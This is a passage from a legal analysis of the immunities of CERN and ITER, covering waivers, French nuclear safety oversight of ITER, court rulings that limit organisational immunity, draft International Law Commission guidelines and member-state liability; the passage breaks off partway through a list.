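An investigation of CERN's own affairs would be harder. If prosecutors suspected that a manager had taken bribes from a magnet supplier, they would want his emails, but CERN's documents are inviolable. CERN has promised to cooperate, but it would search its own files and decide which to hand over. It would have good reason to help if the manager had cheated it, but less if the evidence implicated the Director-General's office.

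### When officials have immunity

Most employees have immunity only for what they do in the course of their duties. If a CERN accountant hits somebody in a bar, the police can arrest him. But if an ITER engineer approves a lifting plan and the load falls on a welder, a French prosecutor cannot try her for the approval without a waiver, because it was an official act.

At CERN, the Director-General decides whether a staff member's immunity would impede the course of justice and must therefore be waived. This can create a conflict of interest, because a trial might also expose mistakes by CERN's management.

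At ITER, the Council is also involved in the decision. Its test for waiving immunity covers staff too, according to the text of Article 12 that Grammatico-Vidal quotes. The Council must be unanimous, so a single member could apparently keep the engineer out of a French criminal court. A member might be tempted to do so if its own industry had supplied the faulty lifting gear.

The most senior officials have broader protection. ITER's Director-General and principal deputy have the privileges and immunities of heads of diplomatic missions, which cover much of their private lives as well as their work.

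In one Geneva case, such protection extended to the separated wife of a senior CERN official. She had paid only part of what she owed a lawyer for his work in her matrimonial proceedings, and in November 1964 he asked the debt enforcement office to collect the rest. After a claim of diplomatic immunity, the office annulled its summons to pay and stopped the proceedings.

The lawyer appealed, and the Cantonal Supervisory Authority of Geneva ruled partly in his favour in the *CERN Senior Official Immunity Case* (1964). The Swiss justice department had certified that the husband had immunity, and the authority held that it extended to his wife even though the couple had separated. But her immunity had already been waived for the matrimonial proceedings, and the waiver also covered debt proceedings that resulted directly from them. The summons was therefore valid, but the office could not seize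 anything until CERN had decided on a further waiver.

The debt was unrelated to the husband's job. Immunity had been lifted in the case the lawyer worked on, but he still needed CERN's permission to collect his fee. A prosecutor should therefore ask from the start for a waiver that covers both the trial and the enforcement of any fine.

Later waiver requests are hard to trace. An organisation can answer a ministry by letter, and if it refuses, there may never be a court case to report. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether CERN usually grants such requests.

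### French safety law at ITER

Article 14 of the ITER Agreement obliges ITER, unusually for an international organisation, to observe French laws on public safety, health and safety at work, nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing and the environment. Under Article 12(4), ITER's immunities do not diminish this duty.

French law classifies ITER as a basic nuclear installation, the category that includes nuclear power stations. According to Grammatico-Vidal, it is the first in France with an international organisation as its operator. France regulated Tore Supra, an older fusion experiment, under industrial environmental law instead, and Britain did the same with the Joint European Torus. But ITER will use large quantities of tritium, and its neutrons will make the surrounding materials radioactive.

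ITER applied for its construction licence in 2010. The application included a preliminary safety report, which a group of experts reviewed and the public could examine in an inquiry. The government authorised the installation by decree in November 2012. A year later, the regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), set detailed technical requirements. In 2025, ASN merged with the state's radiation protection institute to form ASNR.

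The requirements include "hold points", which are stages of construction that ITER may not begin until the regulator has approved them. ITER must also follow ordinary administrative procedures. In August 2025, it asked the French government to extend the legal boundary of the installation to include equipment for treating non-radioactive waste water. The government drafted a decree and sent it to the regulator for an opinion (ASNR, 2026).

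### Inspections

Inviolability would normally allow ITER to turn inspectors away, so its headquarters agreement with France and the annex to it set out how the French nuclear regulator, ASN, can inspect the site. ASN does not always have to give notice. On 19 October 2021, it carried out an unannounced inspection and looked mainly at how ITER was dealing with defects in parts of the reactor vessel.

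ASNR inspected ITER five times in 2025. ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026) lists what the inspectors examined. In May, they checked the repair of a weld. In December, they looked into a suspected fraud that ITER itself had detected in the manufacture of safety-related supports. They also reviewed a 2018 problem in which bearings that protect the building from earthquakes had come loose. After each visit, ASNR publishes a letter with its criticisms and requests, and ITER answers in writing.

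French safety rules also affect ITER's suppliers abroad. As the nuclear operator, ITER must supervise every level of its supply chain, including companies that work for the members' own agencies. In 2025, its inspectors checked firms in Italy, India and the United States, and inspected the Russian agency remotely. France can hold ITER responsible for what a Russian factory delivers, even though a French official could not simply walk into that factory.

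Labour inspectors' access to ITER required a separate protocol, which ITER and the French government signed in January 2009. Parliament approved it in April 2010, and the official journal published it in July, more than two years after the headquarters agreement had taken effect. French rules on health and safety at work applied throughout, but until then inspectors had no settled right to inspect the site.

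These safety rules protect everyone on the site, whoever employs them, but Article 14 does not cover pay or dismissal. French labour law covers those matters for a subcontractor's painter, and ITER's staff regulations cover them for an ITER physicist.

### Why the regulator stopped the assembly

ITER's reactor vessel, a hollow steel ring, consists of nine sectors that engineers have to weld together inside a deep pit. On 1 February 2021, ITER asked the regulator to lift the hold point for this work. The regulator had a year to decide. It refused a week before the deadline, in ASN's *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022). (A tokamak is a reactor that confines hot gas in a ring with magnets, and the cryostat is the vacuum chamber around it.)

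Much of the letter was about radiation and weight. ITER had not shown that it could limit workers' exposure to radiation, partly because it had not properly accounted for how materials would become radioactive over time. It had also not finished designing the shielding. More shielding would protect people better, but it would add weight to the concrete slab under the reactor, which was already in place. The regulator had let ITER pour that part of the slab in 2014 on condition that ITER later prove the slab could carry the equipment. ITER's 2022 calculations left out recent design changes, some earthquake scenarios and the loose bearings.

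The first two vessel sectors also had the wrong dimensions, so the planned welding method might not work. ASN told ITER not to do anything to these sectors that would be difficult to reverse. It advised a thorough design review, preferably with outside experts, before ITER applied again.

ITER's public account was calmer. In *Tokamak assembly hold point*, Perrier (2022), ITER's head of safety and quality, called hold points a customary part of nuclear safety and said the regulator had asked for "some further clarifications". Perrier added that the schedule had not suffered so far and that ITER aimed to provide key answers by the middle of the year. "Clarifications" seems too mild a word, since the regulator's letter had described the shielding as unfinished and forbidden the assembly to begin.

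Perrier was right, however, that ITER could carry on with other work. The hold barred welding, which ITER considered irreversible, but engineers could still place a sector in the pit. They lowered the first one in May 2022, four months after the letter. By the end of the year, they had found corrosion in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, which keep heat away from the magnets. In July 2023, they had to lift the module out again. Taking it apart took about another six months, according to Chip.pl's *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata* (2026).

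The regulator may have prevented ITER from welding defective parts together, but the timing leaves some doubt. The second sector was still months from being ready in early 2022, so ITER might have discovered the corrosion before any welding began. The evidence that the regulator made a difference is stronger for the parts' incorrect dimensions, which it had raised before ITER lowered the first sector. The ASN report for 2022 criticised a "lack of safety culture" in how ITER had handled such defects.

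### What has happened since 2022

ITER took much longer to reapply than it had hoped. After an inspection in 2022, ASN wrote that it still expected a new application soon. ITER then redesigned the project, and in the *ASN Annual report 2024*, ASNR expected the application in 2026.

Under the new plan, ITER would prove the reactor's safety in stages, because it found it difficult to make a conclusive case in advance for the machine's whole life. It would run the reactor first with ordinary hydrogen, in a non-nuclear phase, then with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and later with tritium. Each phase would provide data for the next. This is sensible for a machine nobody has built before, but ITER would spend billions before anyone knows whether the last phase will be approved.

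Meanwhile, the number of sectors in the pit rose from three at the end of 2025 to six by July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Engineers added a seventh in late November 2026, and ITER expects to install the last two by mid-2027. ITER says it is about six months ahead of its 2024 schedule.

ASNR confirms in its report on 2025 that ITER may begin assembling the vessel only after ASNR gives permission. Its approval is therefore likely to become urgent soon after the last sectors arrive. If the regulator then found that the slab could not carry the extra shielding, ITER might have to remove several modules of about 1,100 tonnes each. The regulator should not consider the cost of removing them, because ITER chose to install them first. But that cost may be hard to ignore when seven governments are waiting for the machine.

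The regulator can also relax its rules. On 14 April 2026, it agreed to exempt the vessel from French and European rules on pressure equipment. Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026) explains that these rules came from conventional reactors, where pressure puts the greatest strain on the vessel. In ITER, electromagnetic forces matter far more. The regulator still oversees the vessel's design and manufacture, and ITER has to propose new technical criteria. The physical argument for the exemption is good, even though Nuclear Engineering International reports that the exemption protects the project's timetable, which might make it look like a concession to the project. Welding standards designed for the wrong kind of load would not necessarily make the reactor safer.

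### What if ITER refused to comply?

The French nuclear regulator can order an ordinary nuclear operator to comply by a deadline. If the operator does not, the regulator can fine it, suspend its activity, have others do the necessary work at its expense, or require it to deposit the cost of that work. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges for serious breaches.

Sanctions that depend on money or courts would be much weaker against ITER. No exception that lets creditors seize ITER's property covers a safety fine, and a criminal trial of the organisation would require a waiver. Grammatico-Vidal writes that international organisations have absolute immunity unless they expressly waive it, so a breach of Article 14 would not be enough to bring ITER before a judge.

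Withholding permission works better because the regulator can do it without a court or a bailiff. ITER cannot lawfully proceed until it convinces the regulator, so the work stays stopped while they disagree. ITER would also find it difficult to proceed in secret, since inspectors visit every few months and would notice a welded vessel.

If ITER welded the sectors anyway, France would still have some practical leverage. Many people on the site work for private contractors, which have no immunity and would risk prosecution. ITER also needs further French permits, including those for its tritium. It expects to operate in France for decades, so it has strong reasons to avoid such a conflict, and it has so far respected the hold.

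### How CERN negotiates its safety rules

CERN's accelerators produce radiation, but France does not classify them as basic nuclear installations. In July 2000, eight years before the Large Hadron Collider started, CERN and France agreed that the collider and the older accelerator that feeds it would meet safety guarantees equivalent to those for French nuclear installations, but CERN, unlike ITER, did not submit to French nuclear law.

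A separate 1993 agreement covered radiation protection in Switzerland, so the same ring of magnets came under different rules in France and Switzerland. CERN, France and Switzerland negotiated a single agreement to replace the earlier ones, and CERN submitted the text to its Council in September 2010 (CERN, 2010).

Under this text, CERN writes its own safety rules and submits them to the French and Swiss authorities. The authorities then certify in writing that the rules protect people as well as national law would, taking CERN's operating needs into account. For example, CERN could use a different type of shielding from the one in a French regulation if it stopped as much radiation. The three sides meet at least twice a year.

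If CERN wants to build a new experimental hall, it must give the authorities an impact study and a preliminary safety file at the design stage, then a full safety file and the operating rules before it switches anything on. The authorities can comment and make requests, and CERN must respond. However, no clause expressly forbids CERN from starting while a request is unresolved, so the authorities have no clear equivalent of ITER's hold points.

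CERN does need their agreement on some matters. They approve its methods for calculating how much radiation reaches staff and neighbours, and they accredit the service that measures workers' doses. They also issue permits for importing and exporting radioactive material and have to agree on where radioactive waste goes. CERN must report any significant incident to them immediately.

The authorities can visit the site with their own experts, but all three parties agree on the dates and topics for the year, so CERN usually knows when the inspectors will come and what they want to see. The parties can arrange extra visits if circumstances require them. Advance notice matters little when inspectors check something CERN cannot change quickly, such as the thickness of a concrete wall, but it matters more when they check everyday habits, such as whether technicians wear their radiation badges.

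If the Swiss authorities considered the shielding of the new hall too thin and CERN disagreed, they would first try to settle the matter amicably. If that failed, it would go to the President of the CERN Council, who could mediate or pass it to the Council. This favours CERN somewhat, since the Council governs CERN and may already have approved the hall. But if the dispute continued, a single arbitrator would decide it under rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body in The Hague. The host states would therefore have an independent but probably slow remedy.

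In an emergency, the two states would not have to wait for the arbitrator. The agreement preserves their right to protect their own security, which may include "requesting CERN to suspend the operation of its Facilities". CERN would still decide whether to shut them down, but it could hardly ignore a request from the two countries that supply its electricity. Either state can also end the agreement with three years' notice.

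### Which system has worked better?

The ITER system has the better documented record. A regulator told ITER, despite its immunity, that it could not proceed and explained why, and ITER obeyed for years. ASNR, an outside inspector, also seems to have been more critical than ITER's own staff. ITER's internal inspectors found that in 2025 the project's designers and manufacturers took safety requirements into account in a "broadly satisfactory" way, but the inspectors wanted better record-keeping. ASNR's report on the same year agreed about the records but also found that ITER was not paying enough attention to the effects of its many technical changes.

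Binding supervision probably did not delay ITER much, at least at first. The delay ITER announced at the end of 2022 followed the discovery of manufacturing defects and corrosion, which it would have had to repair under any regulator. Preparing the new safety file takes work, but a careful operator would do much of it anyway.

CERN's system is harder to assess because the agreement requires a letter after every visit but does not require anyone to publish it, and outsiders might never learn of a serious dispute that was settled amicably. CERN's accelerators are also less dangerous than ITER will be, since most of their radiation stops when the beam does, so negotiated supervision may well be enough for them. It also avoids the risk, which ITER does not face, that two national regulators with full powers could give contradictory orders about the same machine.

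Binding supervision looks clearly better for a project that could seriously harm its neighbours. Inspectors depend too much on the operator's good sense if they have to agree on visits in advance and their objections may not stop the work. But ITER has not yet faced the most difficult case, an order to shut down a running reactor. The regulator may have to give that order after ITER starts research operations, planned for 2034, and begins using tritium, planned for 2039. ITER would then have to carry out the shutdown itself, whereas in 2022 it only had to wait.

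## When do courts refuse to honour an organisation's immunity?

Courts usually honour an organisation's immunity. They are most likely to refuse when the person suing has no other independent body to turn to, and many of the claimants who have succeeded worked for organisations without a proper staff tribunal. CERN and ITER both accept the jurisdiction of the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal (ILOAT) over staff disputes, so a neighbour or an injured outside worker probably has a better chance against them in court than an employee does.

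The judge in such a case has to reconcile two treaties. Suppose the melon farmer with tritium in his pond sues ITER in Provence. France has promised ITER that French courts will not hear cases against it. But France also belongs to the European Convention on Human Rights, and Article 6 entitles everyone to a tribunal hearing on their "civil rights and obligations", which include claims for compensation. France may therefore break its agreement with ITER if the judge hears the case, or violate the farmer's human rights if she dismisses it. The same conflict can arise in Switzerland and in every other CERN member state except Israel, which is not a party to the Convention.

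### Waite and Kennedy v. Germany

Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy were British programmers who worked at the European Space Agency (ESA) operations centre in Darmstadt from 1977. ESA never employed them directly. They worked through a changing chain of outside companies, including two of their own, until one of the other companies told them in October 1990 that the arrangement would end in December. They sued ESA in the local labour court. Under a German law on temporary staff, a worker hired out without an official permit counts as an employee of the business where he works. Like the workers in *Beer and Regan*, they argued that this made them ESA employees. ESA invoked its immunity, its council declined to waive it, and the German labour courts dismissed the case at all three levels.

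The men then complained about Germany to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the court held that a state may limit access to its own courts if the limit has a legitimate aim, is proportionate to that aim and leaves the essence of the right intact. Immunity had a legitimate aim, because it protects organisations from interference by individual governments. On proportionality, the judges treated as "a material factor" whether the men had "reasonable alternative means to protect effectively their rights".

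The judges unanimously decided that the men had other ways to pursue their claims. They could have gone to ESA's Appeals Board, which was independent of ESA's management and could decide whether they counted as staff. They could also have claimed damages from the firms that had hired them out. The judges added that forcing an organisation to defend itself in national courts over working conditions set by national labour law would "thwart the proper functioning of international organisations".

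The court's judgment was unanimous, but the European Commission of Human Rights, which examined complaints before the court did, had sided with Germany by only 17 votes to 15. One dissenting member, whose opinion is on the legal database Lexploria, argued that immunity exists only to save organisations from having to litigate in national courts against their will, and that this purpose did not justify removing the dispute from judicial review.

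The judgment is weakest where it relies on the Appeals Board. The board heard complaints from staff, and nobody knew whether it would have accepted one from two men who had spent 13 years on other companies' contracts. But they had not complained to the board, and the court was evidently unwilling to assume that it would have refused to hear them.

### When there is no alternative

*Waite and Kennedy* did not settle what happens if the claimant has no alternative. That question came up after Bosnian Serb forces attacked Srebrenica, a Bosnian town under United Nations protection, in July 1995. They massacred between 8,000 and 10,000 people, according to the International Crimes Database's *Mothers of Srebrenica et al v. State of The Netherlands*. Relatives of the victims sued the UN and the Netherlands, which had supplied the peacekeepers, in the Dutch courts.

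The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the UN's immunity in 2012, noting that the UN Charter takes precedence over other treaties. It also doubted that the European Court of Human Rights had meant its test to cover the UN, at least when the UN acts against threats to peace. The relatives then complained to the European Court, which held in *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica and Others against the Netherlands* (2013) that the lack of an alternative remedy does not automatically make immunity a violation of Article 6. Cogan (2013) reports in *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica v. Netherlands* that the court unanimously dismissed the complaint as "manifestly ill-founded".

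Papa, a professor of international law in Rome, argues that the Strasbourg court should have read the UN's immunity in line with human rights, which could have led it to grant immunity only where claimants had another remedy. That would have helped claimants everywhere, but the court had good reason to hesitate before exposing UN military operations to lawsuits in every country that sends soldiers. The case for such caution is weaker for CERN and ITER, because they do not act for the Security Council and their treaties do not take precedence over others. A judge in Provence could therefore follow the Srebrenica decision and still hear the farmer's case.

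*Klausecker v. Germany* (2015) shows that an organisation can keep its immunity even if it offers a remedy only after a dispute has begun. The European Patent Office turned down a disabled job applicant after a medical examination. As an outside applicant, he could not use the ILO Administrative Tribunal. The office later offered him arbitration, which he refused. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his case because it considered the offer a reasonable alternative, even though the hearing would not have been public.

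### How national courts apply the test

The Strasbourg court has apparently never found that a state violated Article 6 by respecting an organisation's immunity, but some national courts have refused to honour it. *Third report on the settlement of disputes* (Reinisch, 2025) collects their rulings for the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that drafts and clarifies international law.

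French courts have repeatedly refused immunity to prevent a denial of justice. In the best-known case, *African Development Bank v. Degboe*, the bank dismissed an employee when it had no tribunal for staff disputes. In January 2005, the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, let him sue. It held that having no access to any judge is a denial of justice, which gives French courts jurisdiction if the case has a connection with France. A Paris appeal court had reached a similar result against UNESCO in 1998.

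French courts look at an organisation's own procedure for settling disputes before they set its immunity aside. In 2010, the Court of Cassation upheld the immunity of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, against a claim by one of its staff. The court found that the OECD's procedure was independent and impartial and provided public hearings and written, reasoned judgments.

In January 2024, the Paris Court of Appeal went further and rejected ESA's plea of immunity. ESA had refused to waive its immunity, and the judges held that Article 6 was violated because the claimants could not challenge that refusal before any independent court. The reasoning could matter a great deal for ITER, because only the ITER Council can waive ITER's immunity and nobody outside can review its decision. But other French courts do not have to follow an appeal court's ruling.

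Belgian courts have examined alternatives to court most strictly. In *Siedler v. Western European Union*, an employee of a now-defunct European defence organisation sued in Belgium although the organisation had an appeals commission for staff. The Brussels Labour Court of Appeal ruled in 2003 that the commission did not provide a fair trial. It held no public hearings, did not have to publish its decisions, and had no rules for enforcing them. The member states' council appointed the commission's members for only two years at a time, which tied them too closely to the organisation, and a complainant could not object to a particular member. Belgium's highest court upheld the ruling in 2009.

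On the same day, the same court upheld a decision that extended this reasoning to the seizure of property. A claimant named Lutchmaya had won compensation from the secretariat of a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states but had no means of collecting it. The Belgian courts refused the secretariat immunity from execution because the right to a court means little if nobody can enforce the judgment.

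Belgian courts are not always so demanding. In 2005, a Brussels court upheld ESA's immunity against a company because the company could turn to ESA's ombudsman or ask Belgium's representative at ESA to intervene. Neither can issue a binding decision, so they seem unlikely to protect a legal right as effectively as a judge would.

The most far-reaching recent decision came in September 2022, when Austria's Constitutional Court declared the immunity of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation in Vienna, unconstitutional because its staff had no adequate way to settle employment disputes. The court could do so because the Human Rights Convention has constitutional rank in Austria. The ruling concerned the headquarters agreement itself, so it affected more than one employee's case.

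Swiss judges are more deferential than Belgian ones. In a 1999 case against the Arab League, the Federal Tribunal described an organisation's immunity as absolute, but only as long as there is a procedure for disputes with private parties. It made a similar check in 2004, when the consortium that had dug CERN's tunnel sought another arbitration. According to Reinisch, who lists the case as *Consortium X v. Switzerland*, the court upheld immunity only after satisfying itself that the alternative remedies met human rights standards. A Swiss court is therefore likely to ask whether CERN offers a procedure, but less likely than a Belgian one to examine how good it is.

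An English court rejected the test altogether in 2008, when a company called Entico sued UNESCO. One reason was that the treaty on UNESCO's immunity dates from 1947, before the Human Rights Convention took effect. CERN could try the same argument in Geneva, because its 1955 agreement with Switzerland predates Swiss membership of the Convention, but the argument is not open to ITER, whose agreement with France dates from 2007.

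Some courts avoid the human rights question by denying organisations immunity for commercial acts, as they do with foreign states. Italy's highest court did this in 1982, letting a landlord sue the UN's food agency over rented offices, though Italy had accepted the agency's immunity only with reservations. In 2021, Spain's Constitutional Court refused absolute immunity to a tuna conservation body that had dismissed an administrative employee. The Swiss Federal Tribunal rejected this approach for CERN in the Fougerolle case.

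### Jam v. IFC and the American approach

In the United States, too, immunity depends mainly on the kind of activity a claim concerns. The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 gives designated organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments. That immunity was absolute in 1945, but a 1976 law lets people sue foreign governments over commercial activities. Appeal courts disagreed about which standard applied to organisations. One in Washington chose the old standard in 1998, while another chose the new one in 2010 and let a company sue ESA over a commercial transaction.

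The Supreme Court settled the disagreement in February 2019, in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*. Farmers and fishermen in the Indian state of Gujarat had sued the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's lender to private companies, for helping to finance a coal-fired power station that they said had damaged their land, water and fishing grounds. The Court held that an organisation under the 1945 act has the same immunity as foreign governments have at the time of the lawsuit, so the IFC could no longer rely on absolute immunity.

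The villagers still lost, because the 1976 law generally requires a link between the claim and commercial activity in the United States. In 2021, the federal appeals court in Washington held that their claim was essentially about harmful conduct in India, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to take the case again.

The ruling also rarely helps people sue an organisation whose immunity comes from a treaty that binds the United States. American courts still treat the UN as absolutely immune, for example. In 2022, they refused to review an arbitration award that a contractor had won against the International Monetary Fund and wanted to change, because the Fund was immune and had not waived its immunity by agreeing to arbitrate.

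ITER is more exposed than the UN, because its immunity in American courts depends on the 1945 act. If ITER failed to pay a factory in Tennessee, a judge would probably see the purchase as commercial, although the contract might still require arbitration. The melon farmer could not use *Jam* in the same way. His pond is in France, so his claim would probably fail for the same reason as the villagers'.

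### Does immunity depend on keeping the promise of a remedy?

CERN's agreements require it to provide ways of settling private disputes, and the UN has a similar duty. A claimant could argue that an organisation loses its immunity if it fails in this duty. Victims of the cholera epidemic in Haiti made this argument when they sued the UN in New York. The trial court rejected it in 2015, and an appeal court agreed in 2016. The judges accepted that the UN had a legal duty, but held that nothing in the treaty made its immunity conditional on fulfilling it.

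In 1983, in *Cabrera*, Argentina's Supreme Court struck down the immunity of the commission that Argentina and Uruguay had created for the Salto Grande dam, because the immunity was absolute and denied the claimant justice. UN agencies have a duty under their own treaty to provide another remedy, and the court cited that duty as a limit on how much immunity states can grant.

The American reading fits the wording of the treaties better, since the drafters could easily have made immunity conditional by writing "provided that". But states would have been less willing to close their courts if they had expected organisations to offer nothing in return, which favours the Argentine reading. The argument hardly matters for ITER's neighbours, because ITER never made them a general promise of a procedure, so they would have to rely on Article 6 of the Human Rights Convention.

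### Which claims against CERN and ITER might get through?

The table applies these rulings to CERN and ITER. Its answers are inferences, because French and Swiss courts have not decided most of these questions for either organisation.

| Claimant | Main alternative to suing the organisation | Would a French or Swiss court hear the case? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | ILOAT | Very unlikely |
| Supplier with an arbitration clause | Arbitration | Unlikely, unless the organisation refuses to arbitrate |
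| Rejected bidder or job applicant | Any procedure the organisation offers | Unlikely if it offers arbitration, otherwise possible |
| Contractor's worker who claims to be staff | His employer, perhaps the ILOAT | Unlikely |
| Contractor's worker injured by the organisation's negligence | His employer or its insurer | Possible if they do not cover the loss |
| Neighbour who wants compensation | None guaranteed | Possible in France, less likely in Switzerland |
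| Neighbour who wants to stop an experiment | A challenge to the host state's permits | Very unlikely |

Employees face the clearest obstacle because they can go to the ILOAT, which Germany's Constitutional Court accepted as an adequate remedy as early as 1981, in a case about Eurocontrol staff. An employee could argue that the tribunal shares some of the defects the Belgian judges criticised in *Siedler*, since it holds no hearings and cannot enforce its rulings. But the tribunal publishes its judgments, and neither CERN nor ITER chooses its judges. The Dutch Supreme Court held in 2009 that the lack of oral hearings did not in itself make the tribunal unfair.

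An employee who had won her case at the tribunal might have a better chance in court. If ITER refused to pay the damages, she could ask a French court to follow *Lutchmaya* and let her seize ITER's money. The court would not have to agree, but her argument would be strong, because she would already have used the alternative remedy and it had not worked. The man who lost his remedy by filing one day late could not argue this.

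Suppliers are in much the same position as employees as long as arbitration works. If ITER signed an arbitration clause and then refused to take part, a French judge would have good reason to refuse it immunity. A rejected job applicant could also argue that he has no alternative to the courts, but after *Klausecker* the organisation could defeat his lawsuit by offering to arbitrate.

The technician who has worked at CERN for ten years under successive contractors is in a very similar position to Waite and Kennedy. A court would probably tell him to sue the contractor. It might also expect him to try the ILOAT first, even though CERN's internal complaints procedure is closed to him. If the tribunal turned him away, his case would be stronger than theirs, because he could prove that this alternative was not available. The Strasbourg judges' reluctance to impose national labour law on an organisation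 would still count against him.

A claim for an injury does not raise that difficulty. Suppose an ITER crane operator's mistake leaves a contractor's welder unable to work, and insurance covers only half of his lost income. If his own employer did nothing wrong, he may have only ITER to sue for the rest. Awarding him the difference would not require a judge to rewrite ITER's staff rules or decide how to run the reactor. The main weakness of his case is the partial insurance payment, which a cautious court might consider an adequate alternative to suing ITER.

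The farmer has an even better argument, at least in France. His loss has nothing to do with how ITER organises its work, he never agreed to deal with it, and he has no tribunal, arbitration clause or employer to turn to. *Degboe* and the 2024 ruling against ESA both support hearing his claim. ITER would reply that its founding agreement obliges it to compensate people, but that obligation does not give him an independent decision if ITER rejects his claim.

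ITER could probably stop the lawsuit by offering the farmer a fair arbitration. He might accept, since he wants his EUR 200,000 and does not much care who awards it. The risk of losing its immunity in a French court may help neighbours even if no court ever takes it away, because it gives ITER a reason to offer a procedure for settling claims. If ITER offered nothing and lost, the farmer would still have trouble collecting, because ITER would keep its immunity from execution.

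A Geneva homeowner with cracked walls would find it harder to sue CERN. The Arab League ruling suggests that immunity depends on there being a procedure for settling claims, but the Swiss government has accepted that CERN may refuse one for claims it considers unfounded. A Swiss court might defer to that view, particularly if CERN had offered to negotiate.

A court in either country would almost certainly refuse to order a collider switched off, because the European Court of Human Rights has said that immunity legitimately prevents this kind of interference.

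### The International Law Commission's draft guidelines

Reinisch concludes that national courts are generally still reluctant to lift immunity, whether claimants rely on constitutions, human rights or the organisations' own treaty duties. As the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, he also proposed guidelines to improve access to justice. The Commission adopted 12 revised guidelines on first reading on 29 May 2026, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026). States and organisations can normally comment before a second reading, which may take about two years. The final version will be a recommendation rather than a treaty.

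Six of the guidelines concern private parties. Fife (2026), in *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee*, explains their wording:

- Guideline 7 sets the scope, and a new definition clarifies who counts as a private party.
- Guideline 8 recommends settling disputes in good faith, with "due regard" for any disparity between the two sides.
- Guideline 9 provides that states are to respect immunity, in order to protect an organisation's independent and effective functioning.
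- Guideline 10 asks organisations to endeavour to settle their disputes with private parties. They "shall make provision for appropriate modes" of settlement and ensure access to justice.
- Guideline 11 calls for wider access to courts or "reasonable alternative means", such as arbitration or administrative tribunals. These must be effective and must not amount to arbitrariness or a denial of justice.
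- Guideline 12 applies the procedural requirements of the rule of law and human rights to bodies that judge disputes, such as arbitral tribunals.

The Commission had to reconcile competing views on immunity and access to justice. Oyarzabal (2026), one of its members, told colleagues that their main contribution would be to address the tension between the two while giving effect to both. Guatemala had insisted that immunity must never set aside access to justice. Malaysia called immunity crucial for organisations but said that they must not use it to obstruct justice.

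Several members of the drafting committee objected to saying only that states "should" respect immunity, because immunity is a legal obligation. Others replied that guidelines are recommendations by nature. The committee settled on "is to be respected", which is stronger than "should" but avoids "shall". Some members also worried that mentioning the purpose of immunity might encourage courts to protect only official functions. Another objection was that the language on access to justice came mainly from European human rights practice.

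That last objection is now weaker. In *M.L.D. v. Philippines*, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a worldwide treaty on civil and political rights, also called on organisations to provide reasonable alternative means for staff disputes. The drafters took part of guideline 11 from that decision. Japan, India, South Korea, Russia and the United States all belong to the treaty, so ITER cannot easily dismiss the principle as peculiar to Europe.

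The farmer could cite guidelines 10 and 11 against ITER, which could cite guideline 9 in reply. The guidelines do not oblige ITER to waive its immunity or accept a particular procedure, and the committee thought that an ombudsperson could count as a reasonable alternative. In court, the guidelines would probably add little to *Degboe*. They may be more useful when the ITER Council approves its compensation arrangements, because guideline 10, unlike ITER's own agreements, would require some procedure for neighbours as well as staff.

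## Can the member states be made to answer instead?

The melon farmer with tritium in his pond generally cannot sue the governments behind ITER instead, even though they have far more money than ITER does. An international organisation is a separate legal person, so its members do not owe its debts just because they belong to it, much as shareholders do not owe a company's debts. Under Article 15(5) of ITER's founding agreement, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, membership "shall not result in liability for Members" for anything ITER does, fails to do or owes. The next paragraph of the agreement preserves the members' own immunity in each other's courts, so if the farmer sued India in Provence, India could invoke that as well.

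### The collapse of the International Tin Council

The leading case on members' liability arose from the International Tin Council's default in 1985. The Council, an organisation of 23 states and the European Economic Community (EEC) with its seat in London, held a buffer stock of metal and cash, and bought or sold tin to keep the price within agreed limits. When it could no longer meet its obligations on the London Metal Exchange, it left millions of pounds in debts to banks and metal brokers unpaid.

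The creditors sued the member states in England. They argued that the council was only a name under which the states traded, that the states had in effect guaranteed its contracts, and that it had acted as their agent. In October 1989, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously rejected all three arguments in *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia*.

Lord Templeman reasoned that British legislation had given the council the legal capacities of a company, so the council alone was a party to its contracts. He found no plausible evidence that international law makes members liable unless their treaty says otherwise. Even if international law did make them liable, he reasoned, English courts could not enforce a treaty obligation that Parliament had not put into a statute.

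He also saw a practical problem. If the creditors had won, they would all have claimed the full amount from the United Kingdom, the only member against which an English judgment was sure to be enforceable. Britain would then have had to persuade the other members to pay their shares. A French court that held ITER's members liable would create a similar problem for Europe.

Templeman had little sympathy for the creditors, who had good lawyers and could have demanded guarantees from the member states before lending. This is a fair point about banks, but a farmer can't ask seven governments for a guarantee against an accident he doesn't expect.

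Lord Griffiths agreed about the law but thought the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice". He quoted a minister who had told Parliament in 1944 that it was "inconceivable" that a British contractor would have no redress against an international organisation. In his view, the governments that had paid for the buffer stock should cover its debts in the same proportions, but only diplomacy could make them do so. In 1990 the governments settled with the creditors for part of what the council owed.

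The farmer would face an obstacle that the creditors did not, the states' own immunity. In *Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd v. Department of Trade and Industry* (1988), an earlier stage of the litigation, the Court of Appeal held that the contracts were commercial, so the states could not have relied on their immunity if they had been liable. Higgins notes in a report for the Institute of International Law that claims against members may run into that immunity. India could argue that its part in a publicly funded research project was not commercial.

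### The exceptions in the 2011 articles

In 2011, the International Law Commission set out when a state shares responsibility for what an organisation does. The text, in the Centre for International Law's *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organization* (2011), is not a treaty. It covers five situations:

- **Aid:** the state knowingly helps the organisation to break international law.
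- **Direction and control:** the state knowingly directs and controls the organisation in the breach.
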